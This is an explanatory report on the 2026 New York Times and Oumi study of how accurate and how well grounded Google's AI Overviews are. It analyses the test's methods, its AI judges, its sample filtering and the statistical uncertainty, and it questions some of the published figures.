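# The New York Times and Oumi Test of Google's AI Overviews (2026)

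## What are AI Overviews, and what did The New York Times report?

An AI Overview is an answer that Google places above its ordinary results for some searches. A language model, a program that produces text, writes the answer, and Google adds links to web pages as sources. In April 2026, The New York Times published the results of a test of these answers that it had asked Oumi, a start-up, to run. Roughly nine in ten answers were correct, but more than half of the correct ones contained at least one claim that the linked pages did not fully support.

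For most of its history, Google answered searches mainly with a ranked list of pages, and readers decided which to open and which to believe. An AI Overview does much of that work for them by picking sources, reconciling them and producing a single written answer. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a full reprint of the Times article in a Malaysian newspaper, opens with an example from late 2025. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview answered that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about the mystery surrounding his death.

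AI Overviews appear without users asking for them, whereas people choose to use a chatbot. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) points out that many readers may not realise a machine wrote what they are reading. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, says users cannot switch the feature off. A user who wants only links has to run the search first and then select the "Web" filter.

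Google does not show an overview for every search. Its public explainer, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), gives two conditions: the overview should add something to the ordinary results, and Google's systems should have high confidence in its quality. Google tries to avoid showing overviews for highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and they may not appear for breaking news. It also tries not to show them when the web has little good material on a question, which it calls a "data void". It does not publish the thresholds. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of all the searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

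Small print below each overview reads, "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses." On its help page, Google says that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes". Its first suggestion for checking an answer is to compare more than one source, starting with the links that come with the overview. It therefore matters a good deal whether the linked pages contain what the overview claims.

### How Google makes one

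AI Overviews use retrieval-augmented generation, which Google also calls grounding. Without retrieval, a language model answers from what it learned in training, which may be out of date or wrong. With retrieval, the system first looks up documents and gives them to the model, which writes its answer from them.

In its guide for website owners, Google gives the example of someone trying to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model generates several related searches, which Google calls "query fan-out". These might cover the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and prevention. Google's ordinary ranking systems fetch pages from its index for these searches. A customized version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, then uses those pages to write the answer, working alongside the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. The reader sees the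 finished text with clickable links. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)*, a Google search engineer says that Google still retrieves and ranks pages the old way, and the AI then combines the results.

Some of the linked pages may not have been available to the model when it started writing, although this description suggests they all were. *AI features and your website*, an earlier version of the same guide, said that Google's models identify more supporting pages while generating the response, which lets Google display a wider set of links. A link beside a sentence could therefore lead to the page the sentence came from, or to a page the system found while writing and selected as a match.

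Nobody outside Google can see what text went into a particular AI Overview. Webb (2026) calls this the test's biggest methodological problem in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, the start-up's own account. Oumi had to assume that Gemini received the title and address of each linked page, plus the passage the link points to. Google may also have used other parts of those pages, or pages it never showed the reader.

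At the time of the test, it was also unclear how Google chose the links. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. This seems to conflict with Google's description of overviews as resting on "top web results". Fan-out might explain the difference, since a page can rank high for one of the related searches but not for the words that the user typed. In November 2026 Google added a page of documentation, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, on how it chooses the linked pages and checks responses and links. The description is general, so an outsider still can't use it to reconstruct a single answer. Repeating the search doesn't help much either, because the same words typed seconds later can produce a different overview, and one may be right and the other wrong.

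### Launch and spread

Google announced at its I/O developer conference in May 2024 that it was bringing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. Within a couple of weeks, people were sharing bad ones. One drew on a satirical article to answer how many rocks a person should eat, and another repeated a suggestion from a discussion forum to use glue to keep cheese on pizza. Many of the screenshots were fake. In a blog post that month, *AI Overviews*, Google acknowledged the real errors and announced more than a dozen technical changes. It also maintained that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that it already displayed above some results, but it gave no accuracy figure for either.

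The feature still spread quickly. According to Xu and colleagues, it was available in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 countries and territories in 2025. Google reported more than a billion users in March 2025 and more than 2 billion that July. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported over 2.5 billion a month in May 2026. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an audit of health answers collected in September 2026, still used that figure. Since the overviews appear by default, the figure is probably better read as a count of people exposed to them than of people who want them.

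By July 2026, after the test, Google had also merged AI Overviews with AI Mode, its conversational version of search. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai described the result as one search experience.

### What the Times reported

Oumi tested the overviews in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Between the rounds, Google upgraded the model behind its most complex answers from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. According to the Times, each round covered 4,326 searches, using questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. The overviews were accurate 85% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second. In February, over half of the accurate answers were "ungrounded", meaning that the linked pages did not completely support them, a larger share than in October. Extrapolating from an error rate and Google's volume of more than 5 trillion searches a year, the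 article estimated that the overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, told the Times that the study had "serious holes" and did not reflect what people actually search for.

Oumi is a company that helps others build AI models. It maintains an open-source software library and runs an online platform where customers describe the model they want and an AI agent builds it. In April 2025 it released HallOumi, a model that checks whether a set of source documents supports each claim in a text. Webb writes that the Times came across HallOumi, saw that it could be used to check Google's answers, and asked for the study. Oumi used a successor, HallOumi++, for the test, which it had not released to the public.

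Oumi had something to gain from the findings. It helps customers build detectors for unsupported claims, so it benefits from news that Google's answers are full of them, and Webb's write-up includes an offer of free credits on its platform. The newspaper approached Oumi, which eases the concern somewhat. The conflict of interest matters much more for the grounding result than for the accuracy result. For accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-5 compared each overview with an answer key that OpenAI had also written, so Oumi would have had fairly little room to tilt the outcome. For grounding, the verdicts came from a version of Oumi's own model that outsiders could not run. The older, public HallOumi has had some independent use, as Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University chose it for their audit.

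### A correct answer and a supported one

The test judged each overview on accuracy and grounding. An overview was accurate if it correctly answered the user's question, whatever else it contained. For example, if the user asked for a date, only the date had to be right. An overview was grounded only if the linked pages supported every factual claim in it.

In an invented example, someone asks what year a small town's public library opened, and the correct answer is 1931. The overview gives that year, adds that the building was designed by the architect Mary Holt, and links to a town history that includes the year but doesn't mention an architect. This overview is accurate because the year is right, but it is ungrounded because the linked page doesn't mention Holt. It would be ungrounded even if Holt did design the building. If the overview instead gave the year as 1913 and linked to a travel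 blog whose writer had swapped two digits, it would be wrong but grounded, because the blog would fully support it.

Someone who already knows the answer could reasonably care only about accuracy, but people usually search because they don't know it, and the links are the evidence closest to hand. Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, asked the Times, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" His point seems right, but the standard is strict, and an answer can fail it over a minor detail. A reader who wanted the year the library opened, and found it confirmed in the town history, loses nothing if a detail about the architect is unsupported. "More than half ungrounded" therefore doesn't mean "more than half misleading", and the unsupported claim may not be the one that mattered.

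The word "hallucination" can also mislead, because Oumi and Google use it differently. Oumi applies it to any claim that the source text does not support, true or false. Google meant a model making things up when it wrote in 2024 that overviews generally don't hallucinate. Oumi's result does not refute that statement, because Gemini could have taken the detail about Mary Holt from an accurate page that Google retrieved but never linked. The result conflicts much more directly with Google's statement in its 2025 explainer that overviews include links to web content that supports the information in them. An outsider can check whether a linked page contains a given claim without knowing what happened inside Google.

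## How did Oumi test the answers?

Oumi automated nearly all of the work because opening thousands of links by hand would have taken a very long time. Its software searched Google for each question, saved the overview and its sources, and passed them to two AI judges, language models that grade another model's output. One judged the overview's accuracy, and the other judged its grounding in the sources. People then checked a small sample of the verdicts.

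### Collecting the answers and their sources

The questions came from SimpleQA, where each has a single agreed answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) includes examples such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). OpenAI kept a question only if two people independently reached the same answer, though some errors remained.

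As Webb describes it, an automated browser ran each question as a Google search, pressed the button that expands the overview, took a screenshot and recorded the addresses of the linked pages. A text-recognition model then turned the screenshot into text, which Oumi found to be the most robust way to get the wording. Webb gives no error rate for this step. The rate is probably low for clean screenshots, but a misread digit could make a correct answer look wrong, and about a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates.

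Oumi used the public search page, so it graded what users actually see. In an interview with Ortiz (2026) for *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Maarten Sap, a language processing researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the method "good, and unfortunately, the only option we have", because products like this don't usually give researchers a more controlled way to query them. The drawback is that the tester can't make an overview appear. When Google showed none, Oumi's program waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary, so the sample may include some answers that Google shows only intermittently.

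The program also collected the evidence behind each answer. Some links in an overview lead to a whole web page, and some to a PDF or another kind of file. Most often, a link leads to a text fragment, which means its address contains a few words from the page and the browser jumps to that passage and highlights it. For these links, the program downloaded the page and extracted the passage.

Oumi's judge for grounding used only these passages, not the full pages. In their own audit, Xu and colleagues gave their checker the full text of each linked page and used the highlighted passages only as a hint about where to look. If the support for a claim is three paragraphs below the highlight, the claim should pass their check but could fail Oumi's.

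### From 4,326 questions to 1,609 answers

The Times reported 4,326 searches for each round, which matches the number of questions in SimpleQA, but Oumi graded far fewer answers. Webb reports that Oumi assessed 1,609 overviews in the Gemini 3 round, or 37% of the questions, and the 91% accuracy figure is based on those 1,609.

Some questions dropped out because Google never showed an overview. Oumi also filtered out any answer unless every one of its links led to a text passage that the program could find on the page. A single link to a PDF removed the whole answer. Webb's reason for the filter was to make sure the judge saw the sources Google claimed to have used. This design seems sensible to me, since a judge missing one source might call a claim unsupported when that source supported it.

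Webb does not say how many questions each cause removed. If SimpleQA questions produced overviews 64.7% of the time, as the questions in Xu and colleagues' audit did, Google would have shown about 2,800 overviews, and the filter would have removed around 1,200 of them. The real number could be quite different, because Xu and colleagues used trending searches and Oumi retried searches that failed.

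The filter probably favours answers with few links, since every extra link is another chance to fail. If nine links in ten qualified, independently of each other, an overview with three links would pass 73% of the time and one with eight links 43% of the time. The median overview in Xu and colleagues' audit had eight links. The Times article, in The Star's reprint, mentions 5,380 cited sources in Oumi's analysis. If those all belong to the 1,609 graded overviews, the average was 3.3 sources per overview. SimpleQA's narrow questions may also need fewer sources than most searches, so the filter might not explain the whole gap.

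The filter would also tend to remove answers that rely on PDFs of official reports or academic papers, and answers that cite videos or pages whose wording has changed since Google read them. It's hard to say whether these losses make Google look better or worse. When every link in an overview points to a precise passage, Google may have found a clear match, so keeping only these overviews would make Google look more accurate. Long answers with many sources contain more claims that could fail the grounding check, and the filter probably removed many of those answers.

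Comparing the two rounds reduced the sample much further, because Oumi needed questions whose overviews had passed the filter in both October and February. Only 158 questions qualified, under 4% of SimpleQA. Accuracy on these questions was a few points higher in each round than the headline figures, which weakly suggests that questions that pass reliably are also easier.

Webb doesn't give the October round's total sample size, but the overlap allows a rough guess. If passing the filter in October didn't affect the chance of passing it in February, about 37% of the October answers should reappear among February's 1,609. An overlap of 158 would then imply an October sample of about 425. Questions that pass once are probably more likely to pass again, which would make the October sample smaller. The 85% accuracy figure for October may therefore be based on a few hundred answers.

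With 1,609 answers, a figure of 91% could be off by only about 1.4 percentage points by chance, so which answers are missing is a bigger concern than chance. With 158 answers, a figure near 50% could be off by about 8 points. That larger margin matters for the Times's report that ungrounded answers rose from 37% to 56%, because those percentages match Webb's figures for the 158 questions.

### Comparing each answer with the known one

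Webb does not reproduce the instructions that GPT-5 received for comparing each overview with SimpleQA's answer. Under SimpleQA's standard instructions, a response is correct if it contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. A response that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect, even if it hedges. A response that neither contains the full answer nor contradicts it counts as "not attempted".

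Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, but "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect. Oumi reports only correct and incorrect answers, so overviews that never gave the answer presumably counted as incorrect.

Grading is a fairly easy job for a language model, because the judge doesn't have to answer the question itself. Wei and colleagues read 300 grades from their own AI judge and disagreed with two. They also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions. The judge marked 56 of those answers wrong, but 15 of the 56 turned out to be right, so it had rejected fewer than 2% of the right answers.

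Overviews are harder to grade than answers that give only a name, though. In *SimpleQA Verified*, a Google project to clean up the question set, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) ran the standard judge ten times on each response and read the cases where its verdicts varied most. One recurring cause was extra information, as in a response that named the right governor of Assam for a period in 1949, then added that he had stayed in office until 1950. Overviews often add details like this. GPT-5 is stronger than the 2024 judge, so its error rate is probably no more than one or two percentage points, but even that would be noticeable when only 9% of the answers failed.

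### How HallOumi and HallOumi++ work

Checking claims against sources is harder. Oumi (2025) built the original HallOumi to do this. It is small for a language model, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). According to Oumi's model card, the company started from an open Llama model of that size and trained it further on data from a much larger Llama model.

HallOumi receives the original request, the source text and the response, with the last two split into numbered sentences. It checks the response one sentence at a time and gives each sentence a verdict of supported or unsupported, a confidence score, the numbers of the relevant source sentences and a short explanation. A user who wants fewer false alarms can act only on the high-confidence verdicts. Oumi designed the model to make no assumptions beyond the text it is given, so it should flag the sentence about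 Mary Holt in the library example.

The results also depend on what counts as one claim. Webb counts 4,876 claims in the 1,609 overviews, about three in each, whereas Xu and colleagues split their overviews into single facts and got about thirteen per overview. HallOumi treats each sentence as a claim, so a sentence containing four facts would probably fail if the sources lacked one of them.

Oumi thought the existing public tests for this task were unreliable, so it built its own. The test has 2,089 items, each with a document, a response and a label. A large Llama model produced the labels with some human involvement, and a linguist who rechecked 760 claims agreed with the labels on 94.5% of them. HallOumi's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims, was 74.8%. Guessing would score 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored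 52.9%. HallOumi scored 77.2% on macro F1, a related measure that also accounts for false alarms.

HallOumi beat much larger models of its time, but its average error rate of about 25% is still high. The test may also have favored it, since Llama models helped to produce both its training data and the test labels. This alone can't explain its result, because the large Llama model scored only 58.7% on the same test.

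Webb describes HallOumi++ as more accurate than the original but gives no score. It also has finer labels, including "inferred", "embellishment", "common knowledge" and "lie". These are useful because an unsourced statement that Paris is in France is a different problem from an invented date. But Webb's results divide claims only into supported and unsupported, and Webb doesn't explain in the post which group "inferred" or "common knowledge" claims were put in.

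### Can one AI grade another?

A Google spokesperson complained to Ortiz that the study "uses one AI to grade another". The Times article had already warned that the checking system can make mistakes, but added that there is no other efficient way to check so many answers. Webb agrees that AI judges make the same kind of errors as Gemini, but replies that all measurements involve some error, and that statistics can account for it once someone has estimated how often the judge is wrong. Webb adds that the whole field, including Google, uses AI judges.

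Webb is right about Google. SimpleQA Verified, the benchmark Google's spokesperson preferred, also uses an AI judge, so the general objection to AI judges is weak. But we can't infer from their wide use how often HallOumi++ was wrong about these overviews. Oumi relied on a check by hand for that.

People at Oumi reviewed a small sample of verdicts. In one example Webb gives, HallOumi checked 25 accurate overviews and made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negative ones. Webb doesn't state what the 3% is a share of. It can't be a share of the overviews, because one overview out of 25 is already 4%. It is more likely a share of claims. If each overview had three claims, the sample would contain about 75, and two mistakes would be 2.7%.

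Webb also doesn't define "positive". If a positive is a claim that HallOumi flagged as unsupported, the model raised no false alarms but missed a few unsupported claims, so Oumi's figures would slightly understate the problem. If a positive is a claim that HallOumi passed as supported, the model wrongly flagged a few supported claims, so the figures would slightly overstate the problem.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out how to use a human-checked sample to correct an AI judge's results. The basic relation is simple. Let *u* be the true share of unsupported claims, *s* the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. Then:

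share flagged = *s* × *u* + *f* × (1 − *u*)

Oumi's judge, HallOumi++, flagged about 33% of claims as unsupported. If it missed 3% of the unsupported claims and raised no false alarms, the true share would be 34%. If it caught them all but wrongly flagged 3% of the supported ones, the true share would be 31%. Both corrections are small. But if it were wrong 25% of the time in both directions, the true share would be only 16%. That error rate is roughly the original HallOumi's average on Oumi's benchmark. It is a pessimistic assumption, because HallOumi++ is supposed to be better and the benchmark may be harder than the overviews. Still, the estimate depends heavily on whether the error rate is closer to 3% or 25%.

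Twenty-five overviews are too few to measure the error rate precisely. Two mistakes in 75 claims are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from under 1% to about 9%, and that range assumes the claims are independent, which claims from the same overview are not. False alarms also add up, because one flagged claim is enough to make a whole overview count as ungrounded. With three claims per overview, a 3% false alarm rate would wrongly fail about 9% of fully supported overviews, and a 9% rate would fail about a quarter of them. The hand check does make it unlikely that HallOumi++ was badly wrong on accurate overviews. In a later comparison by Agnoli and colleagues, however, the public HallOumi classifier agreed with human coders on only 81 of 100 statements and was usually stricter than the coders when they disagreed.

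It isn't certain which models Oumi checked by hand. Webb writes that GPT-5 judged correctness, but the passage on the hand check refers to GPT-4 and to HallOumi without the plus signs. These may be slips in the blog post, but if they aren't, Oumi checked different models from the ones that produced the results. Webb gives no error rate for the correctness judge, and says that a statistical model put the results within an acceptable range but doesn't give the range.

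The comparison between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 needs more than a single error rate, because a judge can be more reliable on one model's writing than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting the size of the human-checked sample and whether the same sample is used for several models, a choice it says requires justification. If Gemini 3 paraphrased its sources more freely and HallOumi++ tended to flag paraphrases, some of the rise in ungrounded answers would come from the judge. Webb reports no separate hand checks for the two rounds.

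## How accurate were the answers?

The Times reported that 91% of the overviews were accurate in February 2026, up from 85% in October 2025. According to Webb's breakdown, 1,472 of the 1,609 overviews graded in February were correct, or 91.5%. On the 158 questions used in both rounds, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%.

Webb doesn't mention the 85% or say how many answers it is based on, so the table uses the earlier rough guess of 425.

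| Round and questions | Correct | Answers graded | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| October, as published | 85% | unknown, perhaps 425 | about 3.4 points if 425 |
| February, as published | 91% | 1,609 | 1.4 points |
| October, shared questions | 89% | 158 | 4.9 points |
| February, shared questions | 94% | 158 | 3.7 points |

The gain is therefore 6 points on the published figures and 5 points on the shared questions. The published figures compare two largely different sets of questions, so some of that gain could come from October's set being harder. The shared questions avoid this problem, but there are few of them. The one-point gap between the two estimates could easily be due to chance.

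### How precise are the figures?

The margins in the table cover sampling error, meaning the luck of which questions ended up in the sample. For a share *p* of *n* answers, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

In February, Oumi graded answers to 1,609 questions and found 91.5% of them accurate. The 95% margin of error is 1.4 points, so the result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 90% to 93%. Grading all 4,326 questions would have reduced the margin to 0.8 points.

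The gain between the published rounds, about 6.5 points before rounding, is probably too large to be due to chance. If the October sample had 425 answers, the margin of error on the gain would be about 3.7 points. Even if that sample was barely larger than the 158 shared questions, the margin would be just under 6 points.

However, this calculation assumes that the two rounds sampled questions in the same way, which may not be true. If only about 425 questions passed Oumi's filter in October and 1,609 in February, something changed in how often Google showed overviews, how it linked its sources or how well Oumi's software collected them. Any of these could have changed the mix of easy and hard questions. That is a good reason to judge the change by the shared questions, even though there are few of them.

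On the shared questions, the percentages imply 17 or 18 wrong answers in October and 9 or 10 in February. Because both rounds used the same questions, only those whose verdict changed can show which round was more accurate, and Webb doesn't say how many there were. The overlap between the two rounds' margins of error doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same.

Suppose the wrong answers fell from 18 to 10. Google could have corrected eight answers and made no new mistakes. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time, so the improvement would be fairly convincing. At the other extreme, Google could have corrected all 18 and got 10 other questions wrong. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would happen by chance about 18% of the time, which is weak evidence of improvement. With a net gain of eight, the result fails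 the usual 5% standard if three or more questions went from right to wrong. Oumi could settle this by publishing the number of questions that did.

Sampling error also doesn't include mistakes by the AI judge, wrong answers in SimpleQA's key or the effect of the filter. Some of these errors should cancel out when comparing the rounds on the shared questions, because a wrong answer in the key is wrong in both. But they remain in the 91% figure, and a larger sample wouldn't remove them.

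### Did the new model cause the gain?

The Times linked the improvement to Google's switch from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The timing fits, because the February round came shortly after Google announced in *Just ask anything* that Gemini 3 was becoming the default model for AI Overviews worldwide. PPC Land (2026) dates the announcement to January 27.

It's less clear which model Google was using before that. Digital Today, a Korean technology outlet, names Gemini 2.5 as the model in the first round. Google's *AI in Search*, published at its developer conference in May 2025, supports this. Google said there that it was bringing a custom version of Gemini 2.5 to AI Overviews in the United States that week. The Times may have used "Gemini 2" to mean the whole second generation.

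The Times's wording is also narrower than most retellings. According to The Star's reprint, Gemini 2 and then Gemini 3 answered "the most complex questions". When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said that it would route the most challenging questions in AI Overviews to the new model and keep using faster models for simpler tasks, starting with paying subscribers in the United States. In January, Google's Robby Stein said that this routing was live in English for paying subscribers worldwide, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Powered By Gemini 3 Pro For Complex Queries* (2026).

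It's hard to know whether Google's system would class SimpleQA's short but obscure questions as complex. Webb also doesn't mention using a paid account. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* suggests that Search was probably running Flash, a less capable version of Gemini 3, at the time of the test. That seems likely, but nobody outside Google knows which model wrote a given answer. It's safest to read the 91% as a score for AI Overviews in February 2026, rather than for Gemini 3.

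Google's index also changed in those four months, as it took in new pages and dropped old ones, and people edited existing pages. This could make the answers to SimpleQA's questions easier or harder to find, even though the correct answers don't change over time. Google also said in November that Gemini 3 could run more of the related searches behind each answer and find pages that earlier models had missed. It was describing Search in general, though, and the change was coming to AI Mode first. If it reached AI Overviews by February, some of the gain could have come from finding better pages rather than reading them better.

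Some verdicts would have changed even if Google had altered nothing. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 100 searches twice at the same moment, with the same device type and location. Of all the sources that appeared in either run, an average of 66% appeared in both for AI Overviews, compared with 78% for ordinary results. When they made trivial edits to searches, such as changing "what is" to "what's", the sources overlapped less, and overviews with less similar sources also tended to have less similar text.

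Grossman and colleagues didn't grade the answers, so their figures don't show how often repeating a question turns a right answer into a wrong one. Such changes hardly affect the average over 1,609 questions, because lucky and unlucky answers mostly balance out. They matter much more for the 158 shared questions, where the whole gain is about eight answers. Running each question several times in each round would have shown how many verdicts change by chance.

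The new model probably helped, since it is the biggest known change between the rounds. Measuring its effect separately would require giving the old and new models the same retrieved pages and comparing their answers, which only Google can do.

### Accurate compared with what?

The test didn't measure whether people would have done better with ordinary search results, as The Decoder pointed out soon after the Times article appeared. A 9% error rate is bad if readers would otherwise have found the right answer on a reliable page, but it would be an improvement if they would have clicked on the first link and been wrong, say, 15% of the time.

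The missing figure is hard to guess because the overview and the ordinary results usually rely on different pages. Across more than 7,000 searches, Grossman and colleagues found that, on average, only 18% of the sources that appeared in either one appeared in both. The top ordinary result came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites 53% of the time, compared with 40% for the first source in an overview. But popular websites can be wrong, and a little-known local history site may be the best source for an obscure date.

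The closest thing to a direct comparison of AI overviews and ordinary search results comes from China. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026) tested Baidu, Bing and Sogou on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real search logs between January and March 2026. For ordinary results, it simulated a "lazy" user who reads down the list and accepts the first clear yes or no. Overviews and ordinary results were about equally accurate when they gave a definite answer, but the overviews were vague more often. With vague answers counted as wrong, ordinary results scored 62–72% and overviews 56–61%.

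This is some evidence that links can do as well as a written summary, or slightly better. But the test didn't include Google, and language models labelled the outputs. People agreed with those labels in 86% of the overviews and 80% of the search results that they checked, so a gap of a few points doesn't mean much. The ordinary results also did badly on questions where the correct answer was no, which the lazy user got right only 32–45% of the time. Someone who asks whether a false rumour is true will often find a page repeating it.

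NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test that included Google. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tried 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Ordinary search results failed to challenge the stories more often than chatbots did, and less often than the AI summaries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. But Google's overviews debunked the stories most of the time and Bing's summaries mostly failed to, so the group's result may not apply to Google.

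NPR was also fairly generous to ordinary search results, which failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. A page with one good link and several bad ones would pass, even though many readers would never open the good one. Google objected that many of the "failed" AI responses still gave useful context and links.

### Were rival AI systems any better?

Oumi didn't test other AI systems. Pratik Verma, who runs the AI company Okahu, told the Times that Google's technology roughly matched the other leading systems for accuracy. This is plausible, but the article gives no figures to support it.

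Measurements from the same month are roughly consistent with Oumi's 91%. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots, including two versions of Gemini 3, answered 2,100 questions drawn from BBC news reports between February 9 and 22. The best got more than 90% right, but the questions were multiple-choice with five options, so guessing alone would score 20%. The same systems did 11–13% worse when they had to write the answer themselves. The questions were also about that day's news, whereas SimpleQA covers settled facts.

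In a much smaller test reported in *Althea* (2026), a paper about a fact-checking tool, ChatGPT reached the right verdict on all ten claims, Google's conversational AI Mode on nine, and Perplexity and ordinary Google results on eight each. With only ten claims, these differences are too small to rank them. Which?, the British consumer organisation, found that AI Overviews did better than Google's Gemini chatbot on legal and health questions but worse on money, travel and consumer rights.

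The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That is about four times the rate Oumi found for AI Overviews, but the two rates are not directly comparable. Oumi's accuracy score ignored mistakes that didn't affect the answer to the question, and election questions invite longer answers with more room for mistakes.

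A fair ranking would need the same questions, asked in the same weeks and graded by the same rule. Comparing overviews with ordinary search would also require people who saw only the links and wrote down their conclusions. Google is in the best position to run such a test, since it can turn overviews off for some users and knows which model wrote each answer. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz in July 2026 that Google had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data. By then Google had launched Gemini 3.5, so the 91% score applied to an older version of the product.

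## Why were over half of the correct answers called ungrounded?

In the Times article *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*, Mickle, Metz and colleagues called more than half of the correct answers ungrounded. Under Oumi's rule, one unsupported claim makes the whole overview ungrounded, even if a linked page confirms the answer the user wanted.

Webb gives this breakdown of the 1,609 overviews from February 2026:

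| Result | Overviews | Share of all 1,609 | Share of the 1,472 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% | n/a |
| Correct, every claim supported | 630 | 39% | 43% |
| Correct, at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% | 57% |

Webb calls the 630 overviews in the middle row "trustworthy". By that definition, 61% of the overviews were not trustworthy, although the title of Webb's post gives 50%. The 50% is probably rounded from the 52% in the bottom row, which leaves out the wrong answers.

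The rule is strict, but Google applies a similar one to its own models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of Google tests, including one in which a model must answer using only a given document. A response fails if even one informative claim in it lacks support. Google's test exempts claims that don't need a source, and it's unclear whether Oumi's did.

### How a third of claims becomes more than half of answers

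The cited sources supported 67% of the 4,876 claims in the February overviews but fully supported only 39% of the answers. The share is lower for answers because an answer can contain several claims, and one unsupported claim is enough to make it ungrounded.

Suppose each claim has the same chance *p* of being supported, independently of the others, and an answer contains *k* claims. Then:

share of answers fully supported = *p*ᵏ

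The table gives the result for answers of three lengths.

| Claims supported | Answers with 3 claims | Answers with 6 claims | Answers with 13 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 51% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 25% |
| 68% | 31% | 10% | 1% |

The bottom row uses the rate for Oumi's correct overviews, which had about three claims each, with 68% of claims supported. The formula predicts that 31% of these overviews would be fully supported, but 43% were. The unsupported claims must therefore have been concentrated in some answers, leaving others with none. Webb's percentages imply that the 842 ungrounded correct answers contained about 1,400 unsupported claims, or 1.7 each. If those answers also had about three claims each, on average more than half of their claims were unsupported, so most of them probably had more than one unsupported claim.

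The length of answers has a large effect on how many are fully supported. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, the cited pages supported 89% of claims, but only 42% of the overviews were fully supported, because each contained about thirteen claims. Oumi's study found almost the same share of fully supported answers, even though its claims lacked support three times as often. For 90% of answers to be fully supported, about 96.5% of claims would need support if each answer had three claims, and about 99.2% if each had thirteen.

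Webb doesn't report how often the unsupported claim was the answer itself, which would be the most useful number. If unsupported claims were spread evenly through the correct overviews, the sources would have failed to support the main answer in about 32% of them. The real share could well be lower, since a system that picks links for an answer about a date will presumably pick a page that contains the date. It's also hard to separate the answer from extra details when one sentence contains both.

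Errors by the AI judge could also change the headline. If HallOumi++ wrongly flagged 3% of supported claims and made no other mistakes, the true share of correct answers that were ungrounded would be about 53% instead of 57%. If it wrongly flagged 9%, roughly the highest rate consistent with Oumi's small hand check, the share would be about 43%. "Over half" is therefore likely, but it would be wrong if the judge were moderately overstrict. Any unsupported claims that the judge missed would raise the share again.

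### What are the 37% and 56% shares of?

According to the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, 37% of correct answers were ungrounded in October and 56% in February. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* and The Decoder repeated these figures. Webb gives the same percentages, but as shares of all answers, right and wrong, to the 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both rounds.

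| Answers to the 158 shared questions | October | February |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Ungrounded answers as a share of correct ones | 42% | 60% |

The first three rows add up to 100% in each column, so the 37% and 56% must be shares of all 158 answers. To turn them into shares of correct answers, we divide by 89% and 94%, which gives 42% and 60%.

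The simplest explanation is that the Times took its numbers from this comparison and gave the wrong denominator for them. This is an inference from the matching percentages, and a separate calculation could have produced the same two. But in the larger February sample, ungrounded answers were 57% of the correct answers and 52% of all answers, so neither denominator gives 56%.

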